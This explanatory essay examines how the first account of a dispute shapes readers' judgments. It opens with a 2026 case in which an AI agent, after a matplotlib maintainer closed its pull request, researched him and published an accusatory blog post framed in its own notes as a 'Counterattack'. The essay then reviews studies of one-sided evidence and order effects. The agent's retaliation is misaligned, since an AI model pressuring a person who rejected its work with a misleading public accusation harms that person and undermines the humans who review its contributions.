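# How the first account of a dispute that readers meet shapes which side they believe

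## What happened when an AI agent published its side of a dispute?

People usually first learn of a dispute from a single page, such as a post by one of the parties, a news story, a search summary or the exchange itself. They may read nothing else about it. Psychologists, legal scholars and media researchers have studied how much the first page influences which side readers take, using mock trials, invented news stories, retracted accusations and records of what people click online.

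The *entry point* to a dispute is the first page or message through which a reader learns of it. A *one-sided account* gives one party's facts and arguments and leaves out the other's. The *full record* is the complete exchange or body of evidence, such as a whole discussion thread or a trial. In February 2026, a quarrel over a few lines of code left examples of all three on the public internet. One party was an *AI agent*, a language model set up to act by itself over many steps.

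### From a closed request to a public accusation

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain it, and it has about 130 million downloads a month. One of the volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that AI coding tools had brought the project a surge of poor contributions. The maintainers had responded by requiring a human to take responsibility for any new code and be able to show that they understood it.

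On 10 February an account named MJ Rathbun sent the project a pull request, a proposed change to the code that maintainers can merge or close. The account belonged to an AI agent. It ran on OpenClaw, a program for running such agents that had come out about two weeks earlier. The agent's *operator*, the person who had set it up and could stop it, was anonymous.

The small change replaced a function in Matplotlib's code that joins arrays of numbers as columns with a pair of operations that does the same job faster, because it copies each array in one block instead of interleaving the elements in memory. The swap is safe only where the arrays have matching dimensions. Rathbun (2026) wrote in a post that day, *First Open Source Contribution*, that the agent had first run a script to replace all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. The project's automated build failed almost at once because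 some of those calls joined a two-dimensional array to a one-dimensional one. The agent then cut the change down to nine replacements in four files, and the build passed. It listed the danger of mechanical replacements as a lesson and waiting for the maintainers' review as its next step.

Shambaugh closed the request. His stated reason, as the agent later quoted it, was that "this issue is intended for human contributors".

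On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words, *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, on its own website and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent wrote that an AI that could do his kind of work had "threatened him", and that he had closed the request to protect his "little fiefdom". *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second post published the same day, gave a chronology of the affair. After the closure, the agent had looked up Shambaugh's past contributions. Under the heading "Counterattack", it listed its next steps as writing a "scathing blog post", publishing it, linking to it from the closed request, and so making it "a permanent public record". The lessons it drew included that "research is weaponizable" and that blog posts "create permanent documentation of bad behavior". The agent's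 own account thus presents the first post as an attempt to set the public record of the dispute.

Shambaugh answered in two places. On the pull request, he replied to the agent directly and in measured terms. He explained that the project kept some issues for new contributors, called a blog post accusing a maintainer of prejudice a wholly inappropriate response to a closed request, and did not impose the ban that such an attack would normally have brought. On 12 February he published his own account on his blog. He explained in his third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, that he had spent hours on that account to establish "a strong counter-narrative" before the accusation took hold. The agent posted an apology within the same few days but left the accusation online. The press covered the story, in one case with invented quotations from Shambaugh. Six days after the accusation, the agent's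 operator came forward anonymously.

### How far a human directed the agent

Shambaugh's fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*, quotes at length a statement in which the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported the same explanation. By this account, the operator supervised the agent very little. Most of the operator's messages were a few words long, and when the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it was published. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to "act more professional".

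This evidence is thin. Most of it is the operator's denial, which contains a typing error. The published text reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but everything around the sentence implies that a "not" is missing, and that is surely the right reading.

The operator had told the agent to set up a website, blog often about its work and document its dealings on GitHub, the site that hosts the code for matplotlib and many other projects. A public post about the closed request therefore fit the agent's standing instructions, whoever chose its tone. The operator also released the agent's "soul" document, a plain-English file that OpenClaw uses to define an agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, and not to be an asshole. An OpenClaw agent can edit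 this file itself, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had been added.

Shambaugh also gathered evidence from the account's activity and writing style. According to GitHub's activity data, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from the Tuesday evening to the Friday morning, and the accusation appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence that nobody steered the software, since the operator could have sent it a message at any point. The posts have the usual marks of machine-written prose, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes, a wandering structure and a different kind of apostrophe. This helps to show that a model wrote the accusation, but somebody could still have asked for it.

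Shambaugh put the probability that the agent acted without instruction or approval at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the post at 20%, and that there was no agent, only a person pretending to be one, at 5%. He listed several points against the explanation he favoured, including the operator's anonymity, the six days of silence, and the lack of any logs beyond GitHub. A cryptocurrency named after the agent had also appeared an hour or two after the story spread, which gave somebody a motive for publicity, though he suspected opportunists with no link to the operator. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* was more doubtful, calling the coverage "a little more credulous" than it might have been.

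Who wanted the account written matters a good deal for deciding whom to blame, but much less for its effect on readers, who saw the same words either way.

### The agent's claims beside the full record

The agent's central claim was that Shambaugh had closed the request because he had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors", and its chronology summed up the decision as "purely based on contributor identity". This was partly true, since the project did have a rule about AI contributions and Shambaugh did close the request because an agent had sent it. But the agent left out why identity mattered for this task. The software blogger Willison (2026) noted on 12 February that the issue had the label "Good first issue", which projects use to mark easy work for beginners. In his second post, *More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh explained that he had found the possible speed-up himself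 and had spent longer describing and measuring it than he would have needed to make the change. He did this to give a new programmer a safe first task with someone at hand to help. The agent's chronology includes the words "intended for human contributors" but not this explanation, so readers who have only those words will naturally look for a motive and find the one the agent suggested.

The charge of hypocrisy also depends largely on that omission. The agent had found at least seven merged requests in Shambaugh's record that improved performance, and it wrote, "His 25% speedup merged, my 36% speedup closed." The 36% is the agent's own measurement, a fall from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second for the operation in question. But the size of the speed-up didn't decide the matter, because the task was set aside for beginners. An experienced maintainer who took it would have defeated its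 purpose as much as the agent did, and Shambaugh had left it alone although he could have done it himself.

The accusation also includes the line "Not because it broke anything." This is accurate about both Shambaugh's reason and the version he closed, which had passed the automated build. But it leaves out what the agent had reported a day earlier, that its first version had broken the build. Readers of the accusation wouldn't have known this unless they went looking. The omitted detail doesn't show that the closure was right, but it is relevant to the maintainers' complaint about the labour of checking code that contributors had not checked themselves. The agent had conceded on 10 February that it should have tested the change before sending it.

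Unlike the rest of the agent's account, its claims about Shambaugh's motives were ones no record could confirm. The agent wrote that he was insecure and that the request had made him wonder about his own value. Its evidence was a list of his public contributions, which shows what he worked on but not what he feared. If anything, the record is evidence against the agent's story, since someone anxious to keep such work for himself would be unlikely to have written it up and offered it to beginners.

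Retellings often mention that the maintainers discussed the speed-up again after the closure and concluded that it was too fragile, and too dependent on the particular machine, to be worth having. Shambaugh wrote that they would not have merged the code in any case. But they reached that judgment after he had closed the request, so it was not his reason for closing it, and the agent could not have left it out of its post. Going by Shambaugh's own account, the agent's complaint on 11 February that there had been "no technical review" was fair. A reader named John objected under the second post that the two explanations contradict each other, and that a rejection on technical grounds would have avoided the dispute. Another reader replied that a request can fail for two reasons. That is logically correct, but John had a point, because the technical explanation would have satisfied many critics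 and was not available when they formed their view.

So most of the agent's factual statements hold up when checked. They give a misleading impression because the agent left out context and supplied a motive in its place.

Shambaugh was also writing as a party to the dispute. He called the agent's post a "hit piece" in his title and used the word "blackmail" in his summary. The note at the top of each later post states without qualification that the agent acted "autonomously", though he estimated the chance of that at three in four. But he quoted long passages of the agent's accusation and linked to both the accusation and the GitHub thread, so readers who started with his account had the agent's own words on the same page.

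### A quarter of the comments

The day after his first post, Shambaugh wrote that the agent's accusation had been effective, and that "about a quarter of the comments I've seen across the internet" sided with the agent. He said this generally happened where people had linked directly to the agent's blog, not where they had read his own post or the full GitHub thread. He thought these commenters were persuaded because the agent's post was well made and emotionally compelling and nobody has time to look into every claim they read, not because they were foolish.

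The pattern, if real, would be expected if the account readers see first affects their judgment. The surviving comments from threads with a known starting point fit it loosely. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News that began from Shambaugh's post, the commenter japhyr praised his handling of the conflict "in the original PR thread". Japhyr started from Shambaugh's side but had evidently also looked at the full record, so it is unclear which influenced the comment. Most commenters under Shambaugh's own posts supported him, though John, who had Shambaugh's explanation in front of him, called the agent a victim.

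The observation is weak evidence of cause and effect. The person counting the comments was the target of the accusation. He gave no list of the threads he had read, no total, and no rule for deciding when a comment took a side. He reported one overall fraction, with no separate figures for threads that opened from different links, so readers can't make the most interesting comparison. Commenters are also a small and unusual share of readers, and some may not have been people, since one comment under his second post came from another OpenClaw agent.

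The larger difficulty is that nobody assigned readers to links. People choose their forums, forums differ in what they think of AI, and whoever starts a thread chooses which page to link. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the members of one forum already believe that projects should judge code without regard to who wrote it, and that only a tenth of the members of another forum believe this. Somebody posts the agent's blog on the first forum and Shambaugh's blog on the second, and every reader comments in line with what they already believed. Half of the comments under the agent's link will then side with the agent, against a tenth under Shambaugh's. If three in every eight comments come from the first forum, the overall share is a quarter. These results would match both parts of Shambaugh's observation, even though which blog readers saw first had no effect on their views.

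There is no reason to think that this is what happened. Shambaugh's explanation is at least as plausible, and they could both be true. His count would be the same either way. The agent that commented under his post nonetheless referred to "the 25% persuasion rate you mention". His count doesn't measure a persuasion rate, which is the share of readers who changed their view after reading the post. Measuring that would require knowing what those readers thought before, or what similar readers thought after reading something else.

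In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign which page each person reads first, so that the groups differ, on average, only in that respect. Even then, "the first page matters" could mean any of three things, all of which are possible in the matplotlib case.

Someone who reads only the agent's post sees the claim that Shambaugh acted out of prejudice but never learns that the task was for beginners. If reading both sides would have led them to a different judgment, the difference is an *omission effect*. Experimenters measure it by comparing people who read one side with people who read both.

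Suppose two people each read the agent's post and the whole GitHub thread, but one starts with the post and the other with the thread. If they disagree only because of the order, the difference is an *order effect*. Measuring it requires giving two groups the same material in different orders. The effect can go either way, since people may give more weight to what they read first or to what they read last.

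The remaining possibility is *steering*, in which the first page changes what a person goes on to read. The agent's chronology ends with a link to the pull request, so readers of its one-sided account could reach the full record in one click. A reader who believes that there was no technical review and that the maintainer acted out of ego may see little point in clicking. Another may be angry enough to click at once and look for proof. An experiment that gives everyone both documents cannot detect steering, because participants don't choose what to read. To detect it, researchers have to let people choose whether to keep reading, and record what they do.

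## What do readers conclude when they see only one side?

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, measured the effect of leaving out information, using an invented decision about a school. They suspected that people rarely ask what they might be missing, and so assume they know enough to judge a situation, an assumption they call the illusion of information adequacy. Their example is a driver who gets annoyed at a car ahead that won't leave a stop sign, until a mother with a pushchair comes into view. Both drivers agree that nobody should run over a pedestrian, but the driver behind didn't know there was one.

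### The school that was running out of water

The researchers recruited 1,261 American adults online. Each read an article about a school whose local water source was drying up. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school. A control group of 252 people read the full article, which had three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Another 503 people read only the neutral point and the arguments for merging, and 506 read only the neutral point and the arguments for staying separate. Nobody told the people in these two groups that anything was missing.

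Participants all read about the same school. Of those who read the full article, 55% recommended merging. The share was about 88% among those who read only the case for merging and about 23% among those who read only the case against, a gap of 65 points.

The arguments made a difference, which Gehlbach and colleagues concede some people will find obvious. The more interesting finding is that readers who saw only one side rated their information as adequate as the control group rated theirs, with a difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a margin of error of about 0.02 either way. They also felt just as competent to make the decision, and they were somewhat more confident that their recommendation was the smartest one (0.71 against 0.65).

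The adequacy score is a little weaker than its name suggests. It averages five ratings, of whether the information was sufficient in quantity, relevant, believable, important and trustworthy. A careful reader could give half an article full marks on most of these, since removing some arguments doesn't make the rest less relevant. But participants also rated whether they understood enough of the key details to make a good decision, and those averages were also around two-thirds in every group, whether people had read half the arguments or all of them.

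People can feel ready to decide and still say they would like to know more. When asked whether they still had questions, readers in all the groups answered near the middle of the scale on average. They also rated their curiosity to read a second article at 0.70.

### When the other half arrived

Gehlbach and colleagues gave half of the one-sided readers a second article with the arguments they had missed, then asked them to choose again. The researchers had predicted that people would stick to their first recommendation and end up further towards that side than the control group. This prediction failed. Across both groups, final support for merging was 52%, close to the control group's 55%.

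That average doesn't show how much influence the first article kept, because the two groups began on opposite sides. If 80% of one group and 24% of the other had still favoured merging, the average would also have been 52%, even though most of that influence would have remained.

After the second article, 64% of the people who had started with the case for merging kept their first recommendation, as did 68% of those who had started with the case against. These percentages are not final votes. If they were, 64% of one group and 32% of the other would have ended up in favour of merging, and the average would have been 48% rather than the reported 52%.

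Suppose instead that 100 people read the case for merging first, and about 88 recommend it. After they read the other side, 36 change their minds. If all 36 switch from supporting the merger to opposing it, 52 people still favour merging. Among 100 people who start with the case against, 23 favour merging at first and 32 later change their minds, so on the same assumption the total rises to 55. The initial 65-point gap between the groups has gone. Most people have kept their first answer, but many of them would have given the same answer after reading the full article.

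This calculation assumes that nobody moved the other way. Some people who had resisted the first article may have come to agree with it after seeing the opposing case, and each of them would widen the gap between the two groups. The groups were also small, with about 230 people in each, so a real difference of about nine points could easily go undetected. Still, Gehlbach and colleagues describe the final recommendations as indistinguishable from the control group's, which is consistent with the calculation, so most and possibly all of the first article's effect disappeared.

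The one-sided article seems to have influenced readers almost entirely through what it left out, with little or no effect from being read first. Their confidence also fell, from 0.71 to 0.67, once they knew the other side's position.

### Readers who knew that a side was missing

The half-informed readers in the school experiment had an excuse for their conclusion, because three arguments for merging and none against are fair evidence for merging if you have no reason to think that somebody selected them. Their higher confidence was arguably reasonable too, because only the control group had learned that the decision was close.

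Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, made sure that participants knew when they were seeing only one side. In their first experiment, 137 students read about six legal disputes adapted from real cases. Some acted as jurors, reading both sides' arguments and voting. The others read only the background to a case, or the background and one side's arguments, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff, the party bringing the case. The researchers repeatedly told those making predictions that the jurors had read both sides, and that chance had decided which side's arguments they themselves would see.

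The missing arguments were also easy to guess. In one case, a drugstore manager told a visiting union representative, David Thornton, to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. Thornton said he would rather be arrested. The manager called the police, who led him away in handcuffs, and he later sued for false arrest. His side argued that the store had allowed such conversations for three years and only wanted to intimidate him. The store's side argued that the union contract entitled it to keep these meetings off the shop floor. The background that everyone read mentioned the contract, so readers could work out the store's argument without learning any new facts.

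The students still leaned towards the side they had read. In a later experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors delivering longer arguments for two of the cases, and they also leaned towards the side they had seen.

| Arguments the participants saw | Predicted votes for the plaintiff out of 20, written cases | Predicted votes for the plaintiff out of 20, filmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
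| Both sides' | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

The gap between the two one-sided groups was just under three votes for the written cases and nearly five for the filmed ones. The gap was about seven votes in another experiment, in which Stanford students read the same two written cases. The bias was largest when the two sides had similarly persuasive arguments, and small when the jury was nearly unanimous. That pattern rests on only six cases, but it makes sense, because readers miss little information when the omitted side has little to say.

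To measure confidence, the researchers asked each participant for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. People who had read one side gave slightly narrower ranges than people who had read both, averaging 10.4 votes wide against 11.1. Their ranges should have been wider, because they had to guess at the other side's case as well as the jurors' reaction. With the filmed cases, the difference was again 0.7 of a vote in the same direction.

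The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. In the first experiment, people who had read only the plaintiff's side misjudged the true share of votes by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for fully informed people. But those who had read only the defendant's side were as accurate as the fully informed. With the filmed cases, people who saw only one side were slightly less accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. Brenner and colleagues conclude that one-sided readers are more confident but "generally less accurate", though their evidence is stronger for the difference in confidence.

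These students predicted other people's votes rather than saying whom they believed. Their answers could therefore be checked, but the size of the effect is hard to compare with the 33 points in the school experiment. Neither experiment compared people who knew a side was missing with people who didn't, so neither measured how much a warning helps. Brenner's results do show that a warning isn't enough to remove the bias. The bias may be worse for someone reading a real one-sided account. Brenner's students could have worked out the store's defence, but a reader of the agent's post about Shambaugh can't work out the fact it left out, that the task was for beginners.

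### Why half a story can feel complete

People who know that one side is missing might still fail to allow for it, for at least three reasons. They might assume the missing side is weak. They might think about it but not know how far to adjust their judgment. Or they might not think of it when they judge.

Brenner and colleagues found little sign that people dismissed the other side as weak. When they asked participants to compare the unseen arguments with the ones they had read, the average answer was 2.8 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equally strong. Just asking the question also cut the bias by more than half, which suggests that many people had not considered the missing side before.

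*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested this more directly, using numbers instead of arguments. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to bring the total shown to three. Participants had to pass a test on this rule before they could start.

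Suppose the first number is 130, so a participant guesses high, and the computer then shows 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 125. But two numbers are hidden, and under the rule both must be below 100. Such numbers average 70, and counting each hidden number as 70 gives an estimate of about 107, which the participant has enough information to work out.

Many people didn't allow for the hidden numbers. A control group received the same information but saw 70s or 130s on the screen in place of the hidden numbers, and the two groups' estimates differed substantially. Among people who followed a consistent method, 87% either allowed for the hidden numbers exactly or ignored them completely. A moderate average bias in a group, like the one Brenner found, might therefore come from everyone adjusting slightly too little, or from some people adjusting fully and others not at all.

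Further versions of the experiment suggested that people often didn't think of the hidden numbers. People still ignored them when the computer had hidden them at random, so there was no slanted selection to correct for. People ignored the hidden numbers more when the rest of the arithmetic was harder, even though allowing for those numbers was no harder than before. An on-screen reminder of what they couldn't see cut the neglect by about half.

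People may be more confident when they have less information because they judge mainly by what is in front of them. One side's arguments all support the same conclusion, while the full record includes objections, awkward details and replies that give readers reasons to hesitate. Brenner and colleagues concluded that confidence depends mainly on how consistent the available information is. They cited earlier research in which people became more confident as they received more information that agreed with what they already had, although their accuracy barely improved. When new information conflicted with the old, people generally became less sure.

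A recent experiment on shopping fits this explanation. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people an AI-written summary and a set of customer reviews for each of four products. Sometimes the summary and the reviews agreed, and sometimes they conflicted. In optional written comments, 89.3% of responses indicated that the person had enough information when the two agreed, compared with 80.6% when they conflicted. Not everyone commented, and a disagreement about a product such as a dog leash is a minor dispute. Even so, conflict between the sources made people feel less well informed, although they had as much to read.

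The accusation in the matplotlib affair likewise presented one villain with one motive, but the full record is more complicated. Someone who reads the full record knows more than someone who has read only the accusation, but may well feel less certain.

### What the experiments leave out

The published school experiment repeated an earlier one by the same researchers, with similar results. No independent group seems to have published a direct replication of either that experiment or Brenner's. Enke's results support the general idea, but participants in that study estimated an average, which is very different from deciding whether someone behaved badly.

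Low stakes probably don't fully explain this result. Participants may have read carelessly because nothing depended on what they recommended for an imaginary school. But when Enke paid people for accuracy, they still ignored the information they couldn't see.

The lack of prior loyalties matters more, since nobody arrived with an opinion about whether this particular school should merge. Gehlbach and colleagues think this is why the second article worked so well, and they contrast their result with a 1979 study of capital punishment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which many people already held strong views. Most readers of the matplotlib story had never heard of Shambaugh, so they were like the readers in the school experiment. But some already had firm opinions about AI-written code, and the other side's account might have swayed them much less.

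The experiments also could not detect steering, because the researchers decided how much each person read. The 0.70 for curiosity in the school experiment may not mean that people would have read more, since saying you would read another article takes little effort. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) gives a reason to doubt such answers, and its finding was one of the 14 that replicated when Holzmeister and colleagues repeated 26 online experiments in 2024.

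One recent study did let people stop when they liked. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026), participants tried to diagnose illnesses after being given no relevant knowledge, a little or a lot. When they had to go through all the information about a case, people with a little knowledge were less accurate than people with none or a lot. When they could choose when to stop, this difference disappeared. The researchers concluded that even a little knowledge can make people overconfident, which affects how willing they are to look for more. Diagnosis is only a loose parallel to a dispute, because it has no opposing party. But if a one-sided account has a similar effect, some readers will never reach a second article like the one that changed so many minds in the school experiment.

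## If readers see both sides in one sitting, does the order matter?

In the school experiment, the second article removed most, and possibly all, of the first one's influence. Other researchers have found that the side people read first keeps an advantage (a *primacy effect*), that the side they read last gains one (a *recency effect*), or that the order makes no difference.

### A law of primacy that didn't hold

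The psychologist Frederick Lund gave college students a written case for one side of a public controversy, followed by a case for the other. In *The Psychology of Belief* (1925), Lund reported that the side the students read first influenced their opinions more, and called this the "law of primacy".

Solomon Asch got a similar result with only six words. In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), one group heard that a person was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another group heard the same words in reverse order. People who heard the good traits first formed a better impression. Asch thought that the first words changed the meaning of the later ones. For example, stubbornness can look like firmness in someone we already think of as intelligent, and like spite in someone we already think of as envious.

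Another explanation is that people pay less attention as a list goes on. Anderson and Hubert (1963) found some support for this, since the primacy effect disappeared when people knew they would also have to recall the words. If attention is the cause, readers can correct the problem by reading the second account more carefully. That is much less likely to help if the first account has changed how they interpret the second.

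Carl Hovland's group at Yale repeated Lund's experiment for their 1957 book *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion* and did not consistently find the primacy effect that his law predicted. According to the encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies from this line of work found primacy, others found recency, and others found neither.

One chapter of the book did identify a condition that favoured the first side. Hovland, Campbell and Brock had students read one side of an issue and then write down their opinion. Some believed that their opinion would be published under their names. After getting the other side's arguments, these students changed their opinions less than students who had written anonymously.

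Researchers kept finding conditions of this kind, and the list became hard to manage. In *Differential Effects of Complementary and Competing Variables in Primacy-Recency*, Rosnow, Holz and Levin (1966) judged that nobody had yet successfully combined even several of them in one theory.

### Two delays and a faulty vaporizer

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) tested whether forgetting could explain the effect of order. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they edited the transcript of a real lawsuit over a defective vaporizer so that each side's material formed a single block and the two blocks could be swapped. They also varied whether people heard the second side immediately or a week after the first, and whether they gave their judgment immediately or a week after the second.

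People forget quickly at first and then more slowly. The table uses invented percentages to show how much of each side's influence might remain when readers judge the dispute, if that influence fades in the same way.

| Gap between the sides | Gap before judgment | Influence left, first side | Influence left, second side | What Miller and Campbell found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% | 100% | No clear order effect |
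| None | One week | 40% | 40% | Primacy |
| One week | None | 40% | 100% | Recency |
| One week | One week | 30% | 40% | No clear order effect |

Forgetting explains the recency effect well. When people read the second side a week after the first and judge immediately, they have forgotten much of the first side but still remember the second. If they wait another week before judging, they have forgotten much of both, and the difference is small.

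But forgetting can't produce primacy, because the first side is never fresher than the second. Miller and Campbell had to assume that the side people hear first also has some lasting advantage, which shows up only when both sides have faded equally. They did not establish where that advantage comes from, and how well people remembered the arguments did not explain their opinions.

Only the rows with no gap between the sides apply to someone who reads both in one sitting. A reader who judges immediately should show little order effect, while one who is still thinking about the dispute a week later should lean slightly towards whichever side came first. But the evidence for this comes from one lawsuit, and later research found order effects even when people judged within minutes.

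### Revising a belief one item at a time

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on forgetting. Their *belief-adjustment model*, set out in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), assumes that people start from their current belief and adjust it when new evidence comes in. After item number k, the new belief is

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

The symbols mean the following:

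- Sₖ is the belief after item k, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Sₖ₋₁ is the belief just before that item, and S₀ is the belief at the start.
- xₖ is the item itself, and s(xₖ) is how strongly the person thinks it supports or opposes the claim, from −1 to 1.
- R is the reference point for judging the item. It is 0 when people treat evidence as simply for or against a claim.
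- wₖ is the weight the item gets. It equals α × Sₖ₋₁ for an opposing item and β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) for a supporting one, where α and β are numbers from 0 to 1 for how sensitive the person is to each kind.

The weights cause the order effect. The same opposing item lowers a belief of 0.8 more than a belief of 0.5, because the higher belief has more room to fall. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, describe this assumption as a larger anchor (the current belief) giving disconfirming information a greater impact.

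Suppose a reader has no idea whether a maintainer treated a contributor unfairly, so their belief starts at 0.5. One piece of evidence supports the contributor with a strength of 0.6, and another opposes them with a strength of −0.6. The reader is fully sensitive to both kinds of evidence, so α and β are both 1.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting item first | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
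| Supporting item last | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The reader ends up siding with whichever party came last, and their final belief differs by 0.36 between the two orders. The two items are equally strong, so they would cancel out and leave the reader at 0.5 if order had no effect.

That is close to a worst case. When α and β are equal, the gap is the product of the reader's sensitivity and the strength of the evidence, squared. If the reader is half as sensitive, belief ends at about 0.455 in one order and 0.545 in the other, a gap of 0.09. So the model predicts the direction of the effect here, but its size can range from dramatic to barely noticeable.

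The picture changes if the reader waits until the end. Hogarth and Einhorn assumed that people then combine the items into one overall impression and adjust their starting belief once:

Sₖ = S₀ + wₖ × [s(x₁, …, xₖ) − R]

Here s(x₁, …, xₖ) is the person's evaluation of all the evidence together. If both items in the example count equally, their average is 0 and the reader stays at 0.5 in either order. Suppose instead that the first item makes up two-thirds of the overall impression, because the reader paid more attention to it or interpreted the second item in light of it. With the supporting item first, the combined strength is 0.6 × 2/3 − 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. The weight is 0.5, so the final belief is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. With the supporting item last, the final belief is 0.40, so in both orders the reader favours the party who came first.

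The extra weight on the first item is an assumption, chosen to show how primacy could arise. Waiting until the end to judge removes the cause of recency in the model, but doesn't by itself produce primacy. Hogarth and Einhorn also expected people to wait only when the series was short and the items were simple. With long or complicated material, they thought people would revise their beliefs as they went along, even if nobody asked them to.

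### When people have to give an opinion

Stewart (1965) had already tested whether the timing of the judgment matters, using lists of adjectives like Asch's. People who rated the person only once, at the end of the list, gave more weight to the early adjectives (primacy). Those who gave a new rating after every adjective gave more weight to the later ones (recency).

In *Number averaging behavior* (1970), people saw a series of numbers and guessed the average only at the end. They gave the earlier numbers much more weight, as people had done with personality traits. This is hard to explain by a change of meaning, because 70 is still 70 whatever number came before it. Less attention to the later items seems more likely, at least for numbers. (When *On Psychology of AI* (2025) had three language models rate people described by such adjectives, one at a time, the models more often preferred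 the person whose good traits came last.)

The recency half of the pattern is also fairly hard to remove. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found recency when items of evidence conflicted, and more of it when they conflicted more sharply. Training meant to help people understand the task did not eliminate it. Practice didn't help much either in *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), where people repeatedly classified planes as hostile or commercial from two pieces of information and learned whether they had been right.

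But these averages can hide large differences between people. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, used two decks, one mostly blue and one mostly orange. A computer picked a deck and drew four cards from it one at a time, putting each card back. After every card, participants gave the probability that it came from each deck. The earlier cards stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them.

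In one version, six of the ten cards in the "blue" deck were blue and six in the "orange" deck were orange. Drawing one card of each colour should leave the probability of the blue deck at 50%. But participants rated the blue deck 8.2 percentage points less likely on average when they saw blue then orange than when they saw orange then blue. After two blue cards and one orange, their estimate was about 9 points lower if the orange card came last. Whether it came first or second changed the estimate by only 0.2 points.

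Most participants showed almost no order effect. But for a quarter to a third of them, estimates were 25 to 57 points lower when a card that conflicted with the others came last. Many of this group even favoured the deck that the evidence as a whole counted against. One more blue card ended the overreaction. The average of 9 points therefore describes hardly anyone, much like the average bias in Enke's experiment.

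### Judges, lawyers and case files

In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) used summaries of real Polish criminal cases, which are closer to a dispute between two people than cards or adjectives are. They recruited 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. Each of the six main summaries had an incriminating half and an exonerating half. Participants rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10 after reading both halves, and for some cases also after the first.

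Whichever half came last had more influence. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the two orders was 0.21 for laypeople, 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors and 0.08 for defence attorneys. Order clearly affected the professionals as a group, but the sample was too small to show whether legal experience reduced the effect.

Asking participants for a rating halfway through made their final rating more extreme, in the direction of the second half. For example, exonerating evidence moved them further towards innocence if they had just rated a suspect as guilty than if they had read the incriminating half without giving a rating. This is what would happen if participants revised their opinions step by step.

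Participants filled in the booklets at home, so nobody could check that they had read the halves in the right order. But when the researchers repeated the test with psychology students in a laboratory, both effects appeared again. When the same students saw slightly altered versions of the cases three weeks later, only the order effect remained, and many of them recognised the cases.

Earlier studies of testimony are less consistent. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues in which people put the probability of guilt at 0.72 when a strong prosecution came before a weak defence and at 0.75 when it came after, a small recency effect. Pennington found primacy in a 1982 study. Pennington and Hastie (a different Pennington) argued in 1992 that neither effect is universal, and that evidence persuades best when it comes in the order of a story. By that argument,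 the agent's accusation against Shambaugh had an advantage over the GitHub thread whichever readers saw first, because the accusation told one continuous story and the thread was a technical discussion between several people.

Results may differ partly because some experiments ask for an initial judgment. Bergus and colleagues found that family doctors judging a diagnosis gave more weight to the information they saw last, but Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018) found no order effect when they presented the information differently. They suspected that this was partly because the earlier experiment had asked for an initial judgment.

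An early judgment can also make people less likely to change their minds. Carlson and Russo (2001) found that mock jurors who had already formed a tentative verdict interpreted new evidence to fit it. Yearsley and Pothos (2016) found that the more often people judged a suspect's guilt along the way, the less likely they were to abandon their first belief. These effects are the opposite of the one in the Polish study, and no single theory has settled when to expect each. One plausible explanation is that people differed in how committed they were to their early judgment. A number given on a private form is easy to take back, while the students in Hovland's book who expected their opinion to be published had more reason to stand by it.

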